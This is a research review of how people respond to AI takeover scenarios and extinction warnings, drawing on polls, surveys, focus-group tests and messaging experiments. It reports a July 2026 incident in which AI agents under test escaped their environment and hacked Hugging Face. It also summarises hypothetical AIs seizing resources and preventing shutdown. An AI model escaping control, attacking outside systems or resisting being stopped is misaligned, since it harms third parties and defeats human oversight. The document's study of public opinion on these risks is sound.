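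Nobody in these experiments read or watched a new story. A list of film titles can remind people of familiar images, but it does not immerse them in a story or explain how a machine would gain control. The lack of an average effect is therefore no reason to expect that a full takeover scenario would fail to persuade people.

Science fiction may also make technology more attractive. In a survey of 1,015 Americans in February 2024, people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of developing technology to upload human minds to computers, although television has shown uploaded minds as prisoners and victims of torture. People who said they became more absorbed in science fiction also thought the technology more likely to be developed one day. These are correlations, and people who already like technology may enjoy the genre more. If stories have this effect, a film about AI takeover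 could convince viewers that very capable machines are coming and leave some of them looking forward to them.

Familiar films also complicate the comparison between abstract arguments and scenarios. Someone who reads only that humans may lose control of AI can fill in the details from a film. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious told focus groups about AI agents that had escaped a test environment, and participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot* and *Terminator*. As Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) acknowledges, the script had mentioned science fiction and Hollywood, which may have prompted them. But if many people respond to an abstract argument by picturing a film, a written scenario has to replace a concrete image of a takeover that they already have and may find absurd.

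## When a scenario seems far-fetched, and what a real incident changes

Few people who reject the risk of extinction from AI mention films when they explain why. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Most of the Harvard audience later agreed with it. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59 percent of Americans in an earlier survey agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. Rethink Priorities then asked 1,101 other Americans whether they agreed and why. It sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed by the reasons they gave, and a comment could contain several.

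| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | What a takeover scenario might offer in reply |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | Little, unless it makes the danger seem close |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | A route to extinction |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | A timeline |
| People will stay in control | 8.8% | An account of how they lose control |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | Little |
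| AI is not intelligent, conscious or independent enough | 5.0% | A system that does harm without feelings |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | Possibly more grounds for the objection |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | An AI that acts through people and machines |

Respondents read only the statement, so their replies are conjectures. Still, the table suggests that a missing mechanism was rarely the main complaint. One respondent didn't see why nobody could just shut off the computer, and another wondered how an AI without a body could kill everyone. At most 14 percent of those who disagreed, or about 4 percent of the whole sample, commented on control, ability or bodies. Many others simply asserted that AI would not cause extinction. Some of them may not have seen how it could, without saying so.

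A scenario would do even less to persuade the largest group, who thought other problems were more important. They often mentioned climate change, and respondents younger than the median gave this reason more often than older ones (43 versus 28 percent). The statement named pandemics and nuclear war, which probably prompted this response. Rethink Priorities says such comparisons might provoke backlash, but notes that a person can reject the comparison and remain just as worried about AI.

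Many of those who said "not yet" seemed to think it obvious that a danger AI could not yet pose needed no attention yet. One person cited Siri's trouble with dictating text messages. Another had written a paper in 1984 about AI destroying humanity, which still had not happened. AI 2027 addresses this objection by connecting present systems to later ones, although early dates alone did not raise alarm in Menon and Zhang's survey.

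Some respondents rejected the idea of extinction but worried about other harms, such as governments using AI against their own people. They might find a scenario in which humans permanently lose power easier to accept than one in which everybody dies.

The sample was not representative, and people's explanations may not reveal what would change their minds. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that respondents may have made up a reason after reaching their opinion, or might keep objecting even if someone answered that reason.

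### What Americans believe in 2026

Those comments date from the first year of ChatGPT, and opinion has since moved, at least among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent.

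The subject reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent.

Shortly afterward, from September 13 to 15, the firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent called it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes the combined figure of 63 percent from Politico. The margin of error is 2.2 percentage points.

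The risk no longer seems far-fetched to most Americans, and the difference between the parties is fairly small. In The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of those who voted for Donald Trump saw at least a moderate risk. The gap came mainly from those who called the risk significant (26 percent of Harris voters and 17 percent of Trump voters), while 17 percent of each group gave the most extreme answer.

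The Politico figures are the best current baseline for testing a takeover scenario, but they come from a week of unusual publicity and could fall again. They also can't be combined with other polls to show a trend, because each pollster asked about something slightly different. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll for the magazine The Argument from earlier that summer, and *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) appeared two weeks after Politico's poll.

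| Date | Poll | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned about AI causing the end of the human race | 43% |
| February–March 2026 | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% |
| May–June 2026 | Jain | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| September 2026 | The Express Tribune | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
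| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The polls asked different questions, so the table's sharp drop in the spring and more than twofold rise over the summer don't necessarily show that beliefs changed. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent could truthfully tell Politico's pollsters that the risk is moderate, Quinnipiac's that she is very concerned, and The Argument's that extinction isn't likely. She would count toward the 63 and the 73 percent but not the 27 percent. The polls also cover different groups, since The Argument's included only registered voters.

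Measuring a trend requires asking the same question at different times, as YouGov did in March and June 2025 with its question about AI and the end of the human race. The share concerned rose from 37 to 43 percent. The June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance could explain much of that rise. The change among liberals since 2023 is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

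Even people who see a risk may not have a takeover in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. In The Argument's poll, a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their two most important issues. People can evidently come to believe in the danger and still hold the most common objection of 2023, that other problems matter more.

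### No effect, low ratings and backlash

People who advise against takeover scenarios often warn that the scenarios backfire, but they use that word for outcomes with very different consequences. Suppose a control group that reads nothing rates its concern about AI at 5.0 out of 10. If readers of a scenario also average 5.0, the scenario has had no effect, and a campaign that paid for it has wasted money. If they average 5.3 but call the scenario the least compelling of six messages, it has still persuaded them a little. If they average 4.6, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, the scenario has caused backlash, and the campaign would have done better to stay silent.

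People have repeatedly given low ratings to material about existential risk. Machine-learning researchers liked Carlsmith's talk on the subject least of eight introductions to AI safety. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a MaxDiff survey in which existential risk scored lowest of six themes. Neither result shows that anyone became less worried. Ratings can also be misleadingly high, since readers in the AI Impacts poll rated the text about music production third most compelling.

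A vivid scenario had no measurable effect on Field's small groups of experts, and giving an early date for job losses did not significantly increase alarm.

None of the AI experiments described so far found that a warning about catastrophe lowered average belief or concern below a control group's. Hoes and Gilardi had the best chance of finding such a fall, because they had thousands of participants and a group that read no headlines, but ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe rose. A full scenario could still have a different effect, because it gives readers more steps to object to than a headline does. The fall in the first AI Impacts poll does not count as backlash, because that poll had no control group.

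An average can hide backlash in part of an audience. If a scenario raises concern by 0.5 points among four fifths of readers and lowers it by 1 point among the rest, the average still rises by 0.2. About 15 percent of people in the main AI Impacts poll lowered their estimates, as did two experts at Harvard. Some of these people may have found the argument weak, while others may have given a slightly different number the second time. Distinguishing these explanations would require a comparison with similar people who received no argument.

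### Death, fast growth and distance from daily life

Trippenbach and colleagues, two of them from the Seismic Foundation, offer three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction have not mobilized the public: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have trouble engaging with dangers unconnected to their own experience. Each has a different implication for takeover scenarios.

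The explanation about death draws on terror management theory. According to this theory, reminders of mortality cause anxiety, which people reduce by defending their self-esteem and worldview, sometimes by playing down or rejecting the message that reminded them. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore expect a phrase like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" to catch people's attention and then lead most of them to dismiss the claim.

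The experiments on AI give this prediction little support. Yudkowsky's essay in Time, which is about as blunt as the title of his book, raised perceived likelihood more than any other item in the Observatory's second study. In the experiment by Ward and colleagues, the most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves report a surge in internet searches after news of young people who had died by suicide after using chatbots. That interest would be hard to explain if people avoided every reminder of death.

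The experimental support for terror management theory is also uncertain. In a classic experiment, students who thought about their own death became more defensive of their country. *Many Labs 4* (2022), a large replication organized by Richard Klein and colleagues, did not reproduce the effect. One failed replication doesn't refute the theory, but it is a reason not to base a communication strategy on it.

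These results don't test a weaker version of the explanation, in which avoidance shrinks a scenario's audience without making it less persuasive to those who stay. Participants in an experiment have agreed to read whatever comes next, often for pay, but someone at home can skip a video when she realizes it is about the end of the world. Videos about AI disaster get millions of views, so many people do stay, although nobody knows how many clicked away.

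Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how quickly repeated doubling adds up. If an AI system's ability at some task doubles every six months, it grows 1,024-fold (2^10) in five years. Someone who assumes that every six months brings the same gain as the first would expect an 11-fold increase. Trippenbach and colleagues apply this to AI 2027, whose plot depends on AI systems speeding up the research that improves them. They think readers who lack an intuition for such growth find the scenario unrealistic and dismiss it.

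The bias is well established, even among educated people who know about it, but Trippenbach and colleagues cite no experiment that links it to disbelief in a takeover. The 2023 comments about Siri fit their account, but they would fit equally well if people had seen earlier predictions about AI fail. The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project also assumed that the world usually changes slowly, but most of them were superforecasters who had spent weeks on the question, so they presumably understood exponential growth and doubted that it would continue. A bias about growth should also make people underestimate how soon AI could take their jobs, yet messages about jobs scored highest in the MaxDiff survey.

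Personal experience is the explanation with the most support. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that attitudes toward satellite security shifted with how close the danger felt, and the largest effects came when people wrote about their own lives. But closeness doesn't always help. Parents who read a letter from their own child in 2050 supported climate policies no more than parents who read a factual report.

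Trippenbach and colleagues don't separate whether a danger touches the reader's own life from whether anything like it has ever happened. They describe takeover as abstract because nobody has lived through one, although AI 2027 is concrete in the sense that it names events in order. *The Day After* seems to contradict them, because it moved people with a story about annihilation. They answer that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. But for most Americans in 1983, Hiroshima was a precedent, not a personal memory. Scenario writers should keep the two apart, because they can include the reader's town and job in a scenario but can't supply a precedent.

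The experiment with the inflamed liver showed that events also seem less likely when they are hard to picture, which could explain some of the same reactions. A reader who calls a story about nanomachines absurd may be afraid of death, may have misjudged the pace of technology, or may be unable to imagine the machines.

### Dire warnings about climate change

The idea that frightening people can make them deny a danger draws heavily on research on climate change. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed that dire warnings threaten the belief that the world is just, since a catastrophe would harm innocent people, including children. Someone who holds that belief strongly can protect it by deciding that global warming isn't real.

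In Feinberg and Willer's first experiment, 97 students read an article about global warming that ended with either devastating consequences or possible solutions. Among students who believed strongly in a just world, those who read the dire ending were more skeptical afterward than those who read the hopeful one. In the second experiment, 45 people did a word task that made them think of either a just or an unjust world, then watched a frightening video. Those who had been thinking of a just world were more skeptical afterward and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

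Neither experiment compared a dire message with no message. The results suggest that some people respond badly to a message about a catastrophe that offers no solution, but they don't show that such a message is worse than none. The samples were also small, particularly for detecting an effect that depends on a reader's beliefs.

Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues ran a much bigger test in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024). They tried 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries, with a control group. One intervention presented the effects of climate change in the style of gloomy news coverage, to provoke negative emotions. It increased willingness to share climate information by about 12 percent, more than any other intervention. Belief and policy support rose much less. Making climate change feel closer raised belief the most, by 2.3 percent, and writing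 a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 percent.

The researchers also let participants earn real trees by working through a tedious task on screen. No intervention increased the number of trees, and several reduced it below the control group's. The drop was in effort rather than belief, and participants who had just completed a long intervention may have been tired.

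The tournament suggests that gloom can help a takeover scenario spread without much changing what people believe or do. The popularity of AI disaster videos fits that pattern. The comparison is imperfect because most people had opinions on climate change long before 2024, and the interventions worked mainly on non-skeptics. Opinions on AI takeover are newer and may be easier to move in either direction. Feinberg and Willer's hopeful ending also points to something scenario writers can control, which is whether the story includes a way to prevent the disaster.

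### What the Hugging Face incident changed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The full extent of the incident came to light between Engagious's two rounds of dial tests on AI risk, which gave Engagious an unplanned chance to use a real event instead of a warning in the second round.

The firm ran the tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20. It started with problems people already worried about, such as jobs, data centers, privacy and harm to children, to gain credibility before introducing catastrophic risks. The script then covered regulation.

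In the first round, the part of the script about catastrophe relied on authority. It cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who themselves run AI companies, as the reason people should worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Distrust of the messengers may be part of the reason. In the Quinnipiac University Poll two months later, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But people can distrust these leaders and still think their fear is sincere. About half of the respondents in the Politico poll thought AI leaders sincerely believed their warnings about the end of humanity, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. Many people also read Hubinger's post as marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. These national figures don't explain why liberals were more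 receptive than conservatives.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of what had happened at Hugging Face and why it was alarming. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says future risks that had looked like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible. Engagious had not expected to need a real example of harm.

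Conservatives still accepted regulation only grudgingly, and they preferred specific measures, such as a switch to turn off an AI in a crisis, to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals still doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently. Participants in the first round had supported all six proposed measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so the incident mainly strengthened belief in the danger.

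The tests are weak evidence about how much the incident contributed. Engagious did not randomly assign participants to hear about either the executives or Hugging Face, so the August groups may have been easier to persuade from the start. The company also changed other parts of the script. It dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had drawn a weak response because users didn't think it applied to them, and instead claimed that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. It also added an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, which could itself make a strange story easier to accept.

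Focus groups are small, and Engagious didn't publish the number of participants or the size of the effect. People in a focus group also hear one another react, so one horrified participant can influence the rest.

The comparison also doesn't test a takeover scenario against an abstract argument. The July script appealed to authority, and the August script described a real event. Neither gave an abstract argument about AI goals or described a takeover from beginning to end. An invented scenario might have worked as well as the real incident, or it might have sounded to conservatives like more speculation.

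There is some reason to think it mattered that the incident was real. Engagious also tested a script in favor of AI, and participants did not believe its promises of enormous gains in health, food production and the economy. They seem to have distrusted grand predictions about AI, whether hopeful or frightening, but the incident had already happened. It did not affect their own lives, and many had presumably never heard of Hugging Face, so a precedent seems to have been enough without a personal connection.

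Real incidents don't always persuade, though. Wilson's abstract text also mentioned real incidents, such as the paused game of Tetris, but it raised concern less than his other texts did. Those incidents are odd and fairly harmless, whereas in the Hugging Face incident AI agents attacked an outside company. The account Engagious used included escape, hacking and deception, which are familiar steps in takeover stories.

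A scenario writer can use this overlap. A scenario with ten steps, each 90 percent likely, has a probability of about 35 percent. If readers accept that the first three steps have already occurred, it rises to about 48 percent (0.9^7). The gain is smaller if they regard the incident as a minor version of those steps. The incident also doesn't make later steps more plausible, such as building a weapon or defeating an army, and skeptics like Buterin have focused their objections on those. Some readers may even find the incident reassuring because humanity survived an AI's escape.

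National polls suggest that an incident has little influence on people who never hear a clear account of it. Conservatives in the focus groups came to see catastrophe as plausible once they heard the story of the Hugging Face attack. But in YouGov's polls, the share of conservatives who worried about AI ending humanity was no higher in September 2026, two months after the attack, than in 2023. Perhaps most of them had still not heard about it. Those who had may also have heard Trump dismiss existential risk, which was not part of the focus groups' script.

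## From belief to support for regulation

People who come to believe that AI could kill them do not necessarily want the government to regulate it. Some expect officials to enforce the rules badly, as a few liberals in the focus groups did, and others expect a rival country to ignore them. Many people also want strict rules for reasons unrelated to takeover, such as concern for their jobs or children. A takeover scenario could therefore make takeover seem more likely without increasing support for regulation, and a message that never mentions takeover could increase that support.

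### Wanting rules without fearing extinction

More Americans support safety rules for AI than are concerned that it could threaten human survival. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned about the threat to human survival. At least 13 percent therefore supported the standards without being very or somewhat concerned. In Engagious's first round of focus groups, participants backed all six proposed measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

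Public demand for AI regulation also predates the recent publicity about extinction. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* describes a 2025 survey in which 41 percent of Americans said federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27 percent said it would go too far. Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found strong support for regulating AI in an experiment in seven countries.

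Fewer people want a pause in development. In the Politico poll of mid-September 2026, 48 percent of Americans favored pausing AI development to reduce the risks, 31 percent wanted it to continue and 22 percent did not know. Since 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, at least 15 percent saw such a risk but did not favor a pause.

Support for a pause also depends on politics. According to The Blaze, 17 percent of Harris voters and the same share of Trump voters thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, but 58 percent of Harris voters favored a pause, compared with 44 percent of Trump voters. Trump voters were more likely to want development to continue (40 versus 28 percent).

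Some of the 48 percent who chose a pause could have done so because they were content with today's chatbots, not out of fear. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the same six-country poll, explains that the option combined the ideas that AI is good enough today and that a pause would reduce the risks. The alternative was to continue for the sake of significant benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in Britain. Some supporters might also have preferred a milder option, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

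### Fear, hope and the expectation that rules will work

Polls cannot show whether policy support would rise if more people believed in the danger. Johanna Roniger came closer to answering this in an experiment for her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles she had written. All three explained that AI seemed to be advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused them or if they got out of control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

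Afterward, participants rated the risk and said which emotions they had felt while reading. They also said whether they would support a federal agency for AI like the one that approves drugs, and whether they would support a six-month pause on some AI development. Only the middle column of the table shows effects of the articles, since the last column lists correlations, which may have other causes.

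| Outcome | Effect of the articles (randomized) | What went with higher scores (correlational) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Highest after the fear article, then the mixed one, then the hope one | More fear; finding the article credible |
| Support for a federal agency | Higher after all three than in the control group, with no significant difference among the three | Expecting regulation to work; finding the article credible; more fear |
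| Support for a six-month pause | Highest after the fear article | More fear; less hope; being older; being a woman |
| Intention to read or talk about the risks | Slightly higher after the fear and hope articles than in the control group | Stronger emotions, whether fearful or hopeful |

On a seven-point scale, 9 percent of people who read the fear article rated the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's.

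The effects on support for an agency are harder to judge. With about 300 people per group, a difference between two groups has to be at least about 0.16 SD to count as statistically significant. The articles therefore probably raised support by at least that much and probably differed from each other by less. The study could easily have missed a real difference of 0.1 SD between fear and hope.

Average support for an agency was highest after the hope article, even though that article raised perceived risk the least. Roniger attributes this at least partly to its readers' stronger belief that regulation would work and to the article's greater credibility. If she is right, a message can increase support for regulation by making people more confident that it would work, without making the danger seem greater.

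That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. Roniger asked people how effective regulation seemed after they had read the article, but did not randomly vary it, and someone who already likes regulation will tend to say that it works. A better test would give half the readers of the same article an extra paragraph on how safety rules reduced deaths in aviation.

The possibility still matters for takeover scenarios, because many of them show institutions failing. In AI 2027, for example, the oversight committee votes to keep using a suspect AI. A reader could finish the story more afraid of AI, which might raise support for regulation, but also less confident that any committee would help, which might lower it.

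Unlike support for a new agency, support for a pause was lower among people who felt more hope, perhaps because they saw less need to stop something that others were already making safe. Ending a scenario with people solving the problem might therefore help a campaign for a new agency but weaken a campaign for a pause.

Support for regulation also varies by party. In her replies to readers, Roniger notes that Republicans perceived a higher risk to begin with but supported regulation less. The conservatives in the Engagious focus groups likewise came to find catastrophe plausible but accepted regulation only grudgingly. A more frightening scenario may not reduce the main obstacle for such an audience, their distrust of the government that would write the rules.

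Roniger advises caution about her own findings, saying she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing the statistical analyses. The articles also differed in more than their emotional tone, and there was only one of each kind. None of them was a takeover scenario. She suggests that future research compare analogies, technical explanations and sample scenarios.

Other studies that measured both belief and support are even less conclusive. Kestin and Soares found that as estimates of the risk rose at Harvard, agreement that reducing it should be a global priority rose only from 93 to 96 percent, but it had little room to rise. In Wilson's pilot study, 52 percent of those who read about the eight-year-old's company said they had become moderately or much more concerned, and 56 percent said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation.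 These could be largely the same people, but they were reporting their own changes, and people who say they are more worried may feel obliged to want more regulation.

Ashkinaze and colleagues' writing program also raised support for satellite security, apparently by making the issue feel closer. They did not ask participants how likely they thought an attack was.

### How a MaxDiff survey ranks messages

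Campaigners who doubt that extinction is a useful subject often cite the MaxDiff survey that Trippenbach and colleagues ran on October 20 and 21, 2025. In it, 1,063 Americans chose which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent chose 15 times, each time from four randomly selected messages.

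A simple way to score such choices is to count how often people picked a message as most compelling and subtract how often they picked it as least compelling. In an invented example, 100 people each see the same four messages once.

| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +15 |
| Inequality | 18 | 30 | −12 |
| Extinction | 12 | 45 | −33 |

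In the real survey, messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also scored very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, while people more often picked those about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

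The ranking is fairly precise for these 18 messages, because each appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18). Every choice adds one point to one message and takes one from another, so the scores always add up to zero, and a message can score below zero without putting people off. Suppose the four messages in the example would persuade 10, 9, 8 and 7 people in 100 to sign a petition, and everyone ranks them in that order. The message about extinction would score −100, the lowest possible score, although it would win 70 percent as many signatures as the best one. Without a control group, the survey cannot show whether any message increased support or caused backlash.

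It also compared different topics. Losing a job and going extinct differ in severity, familiarity and likelihood, so a preference for messages about jobs does not show that people prefer concrete messages to abstract ones. To test that, the researchers would have had to compare a general statement about takeover with one describing how it could happen. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people respond to what feels concrete and immediate, but immediacy alone could explain the result.

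Messages about weapons of mass destruction complicate the case against catastrophic themes. They outscored messages on inequality and mental health, even though such weapons could kill millions of people and are the means of extinction in AI 2027. People may find a catastrophe more compelling when they know what would cause it. Global security concerns may also have raised the scores, as Trippenbach and colleagues suspect.

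A one-sentence story on the theme of mental health did especially badly: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It lowered the average for the whole theme. The theme's other two messages averaged about zero.

The sentence has a narrator and a turn of events, but it is too short for readers to become absorbed in it, and it does not explain what the chatbot did. Readers may also have disliked the idea of an AI therapist or found the speaker unreliable. With only three messages per theme, one low score like this can strongly affect a theme's average. If the study had used three different messages about existential risk, that theme might not have ranked last.

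Messages about jobs and children were more compelling when they stressed a risk. From this, Trippenbach and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that tangible messages work better than appeals to consensus or "emotionally vivid but detached storytelling". But each theme had only three messages, and each tactic only one or two examples per theme, so the wording of a single message could explain the difference.

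A high-scoring theme may also fail to prompt political action, such as calls to legislators. Job loss was the most compelling theme in the survey, but people in focus groups rarely saw losing a job to AI as a political matter, even though they cared a great deal about their jobs. They often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

### Attention to extinction in September 2026

Trippenbach and colleagues argued more broadly in November 2025 that three years of prominent extinction warnings had not mobilized the public. Online searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but remained rare. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news spread of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

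Less than a year later, Coxon's warning about extinction reached a mass audience. At a forum in Washington the following week, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both called for a stronger response to AI, according to Common Dreams. Sanders had also proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. These events show that the threat of extinction can hold the public's attention and bring political opponents together.

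Some of what Trippenbach and colleagues said could still be right. They expected blunt warnings to get people's attention and then be dismissed, and attention in September cannot show what people will support a year later. Coxon was also a researcher leaving a leading AI company, two months after AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. The same words from a campaign group in a quieter year might have gone unnoticed.

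It was not a success for takeover scenarios either, because Coxon did not offer one. His post suggests that a warning can reach an enormous audience without a detailed mechanism if the right person gives it at the right time.

Trippenbach and colleagues would rather start with public concern about jobs and children and use it to win rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. For instance, anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this to environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air, wildlife and energy. They acknowledge that the strategy could produce only a narrow rule, such as an age limit for chatbots, which would do nothing to stop an AI from escaping its developer's control.

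### Longer descriptions of the same dangers

Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychological research, tested whether more detail about a danger makes people worry more (Travis M., *Study Report*). In October 2025, it recruited 403 Americans to rate their concern about 16 possible problems with AI from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). A random subset read only a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the rest also read a longer description with examples.

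One of the problems was superintelligence, which was defined as an AI far more capable than people that could gain the power to shape civilization, perhaps harmfully. The longer text described a hypothetical billion such AIs working together, and then a single one whose only goal was to make as much money as possible. That AI would have a reason to seize every resource on the planet and to prevent anyone from stopping it. The argument is still mostly abstract, because it explains a motive but gives no sequence of events.

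People who read the longer descriptions were 0.14 points more concerned across all 16 problems, but the difference was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that the added detail made no difference and that making risks more vivid did not reliably increase concern.

The experiment was too small to support the first of those conclusions. A quarter of participants had an average concern below 2, and the median was 2.63, which suggests an SD of about 0.9. That makes the difference about 0.16 SD, slightly larger than the effect of an individual victim in the much bigger experiment by Ward and colleagues. With 200 people per group, the result is compatible with anything from no effect to an increase of about 0.3 points. The average over 16 problems could also hide a larger effect on concern about superintelligence, which readers may have needed explained more than scams or job losses.

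Superintelligence ranked 13th of the 16 problems. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control came first, followed by the loss of jobs. Average concern about superintelligence was still above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), so a low rank again did not mean indifference. "Ceding of more and more control to AIs" ranked seventh, which might encourage writers of gradual takeover stories like Wilson's. But the averages in the middle of the list were close together, so this difference in rank could be due to chance.

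People who worried about one problem also tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between two concerns was 0.48, and a single general factor accounted for about half the variation in all the answers. This makes the correlations in Roniger's study harder to interpret. A person who is uneasy about AI in general may report more fear after reading an article and also want more regulation, even if the fear did not cause them to want it.

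Participants did not answer questions about policy, so the experiment cannot show whether longer descriptions would have changed their support for regulation.

### Job losses, profits and strict rules

Imagining a different outcome can change how much regulation people want, even when their beliefs about the future stay the same. The online magazine Social Europe (2026) presents a survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries, conducted before the Hugging Face incident and the warnings of September 2026. Respondents considered three scenarios in which companies replace workers with AI, and said how strictly governments should regulate this.

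On average, support for strict regulation was highest when the job losses brought companies no extra profit, lower when profits rose, and lowest when new jobs appeared alongside the losses. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the scenario mattered at least as much as ideology. When new jobs appeared, the predicted preference fell below moderate regulation for every ideological group except the left, and it nearly did for the left too.

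Higher profits reduced the demand for strict rules, which is surprising because one might expect people to resent companies that get rich by firing workers. Respondents seem to have weighed the harm against any benefit, even one that went mainly to company owners.

The article does not report whether each respondent saw one scenario at random or judged all three. If they judged all three, they could see how the scenarios differed and may have felt they should give different answers. Scartascini (2025) registered a series of survey experiments on a similar question in Latin America, *Framing Artificial Intelligence and Labor Displacement*, but no results appear to be public.

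Unlike AI 2027, each of these scenarios states an outcome without telling a story or explaining how the workers lost their jobs. Respondents did not have to judge how likely the outcome was, because the question presented it as given. The results therefore show that people want stricter rules when a harm comes with fewer benefits, but they do not show that explaining how the harm comes about increases support for such rules.

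Writers of takeover scenarios may still have to think about AI's benefits. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, Sable gains power because people hope it will find cures for cancer. Such benefits explain why anyone would trust a dangerous system, but they may also remind readers what they could lose under strict rules. Extinction would presumably outweigh any cure for readers who believe the ending, but readers who do not believe it might think mainly about the cures.

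In all 11 countries, a majority also supported an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, which produces text and images. Support ranged from around 60 percent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 percent in Britain.

### Stories and facts for legislators

Public support matters only if lawmakers act on it, and advocates also write to lawmakers directly. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested whether stories or facts get more of lawmakers' attention. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices, inviting them to a webinar on AI policy.

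They randomly varied the email's content and emphasis. It contained a narrative, expert information or, as a control, only background on the think tank, and it emphasized either international competition in technology or the ethical problems of AI. One narrative was about growing competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

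Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether anyone clicked a link to a story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar. Engagement was 34 percent higher with a narrative than with the control email, and 28 percent higher with expert information. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, about 134 would have responded to a narrative and 128 to expert information. Schiff and Schiff treat narratives and expert information as equally effective.

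This large, preregistered experiment recorded what people did, and the recipients did not know they were taking part in a survey about persuasion. Few tests of messages about AI share these strengths. The result gives advocates no reason to replace facts with stories, or stories with facts, when they write to legislators.

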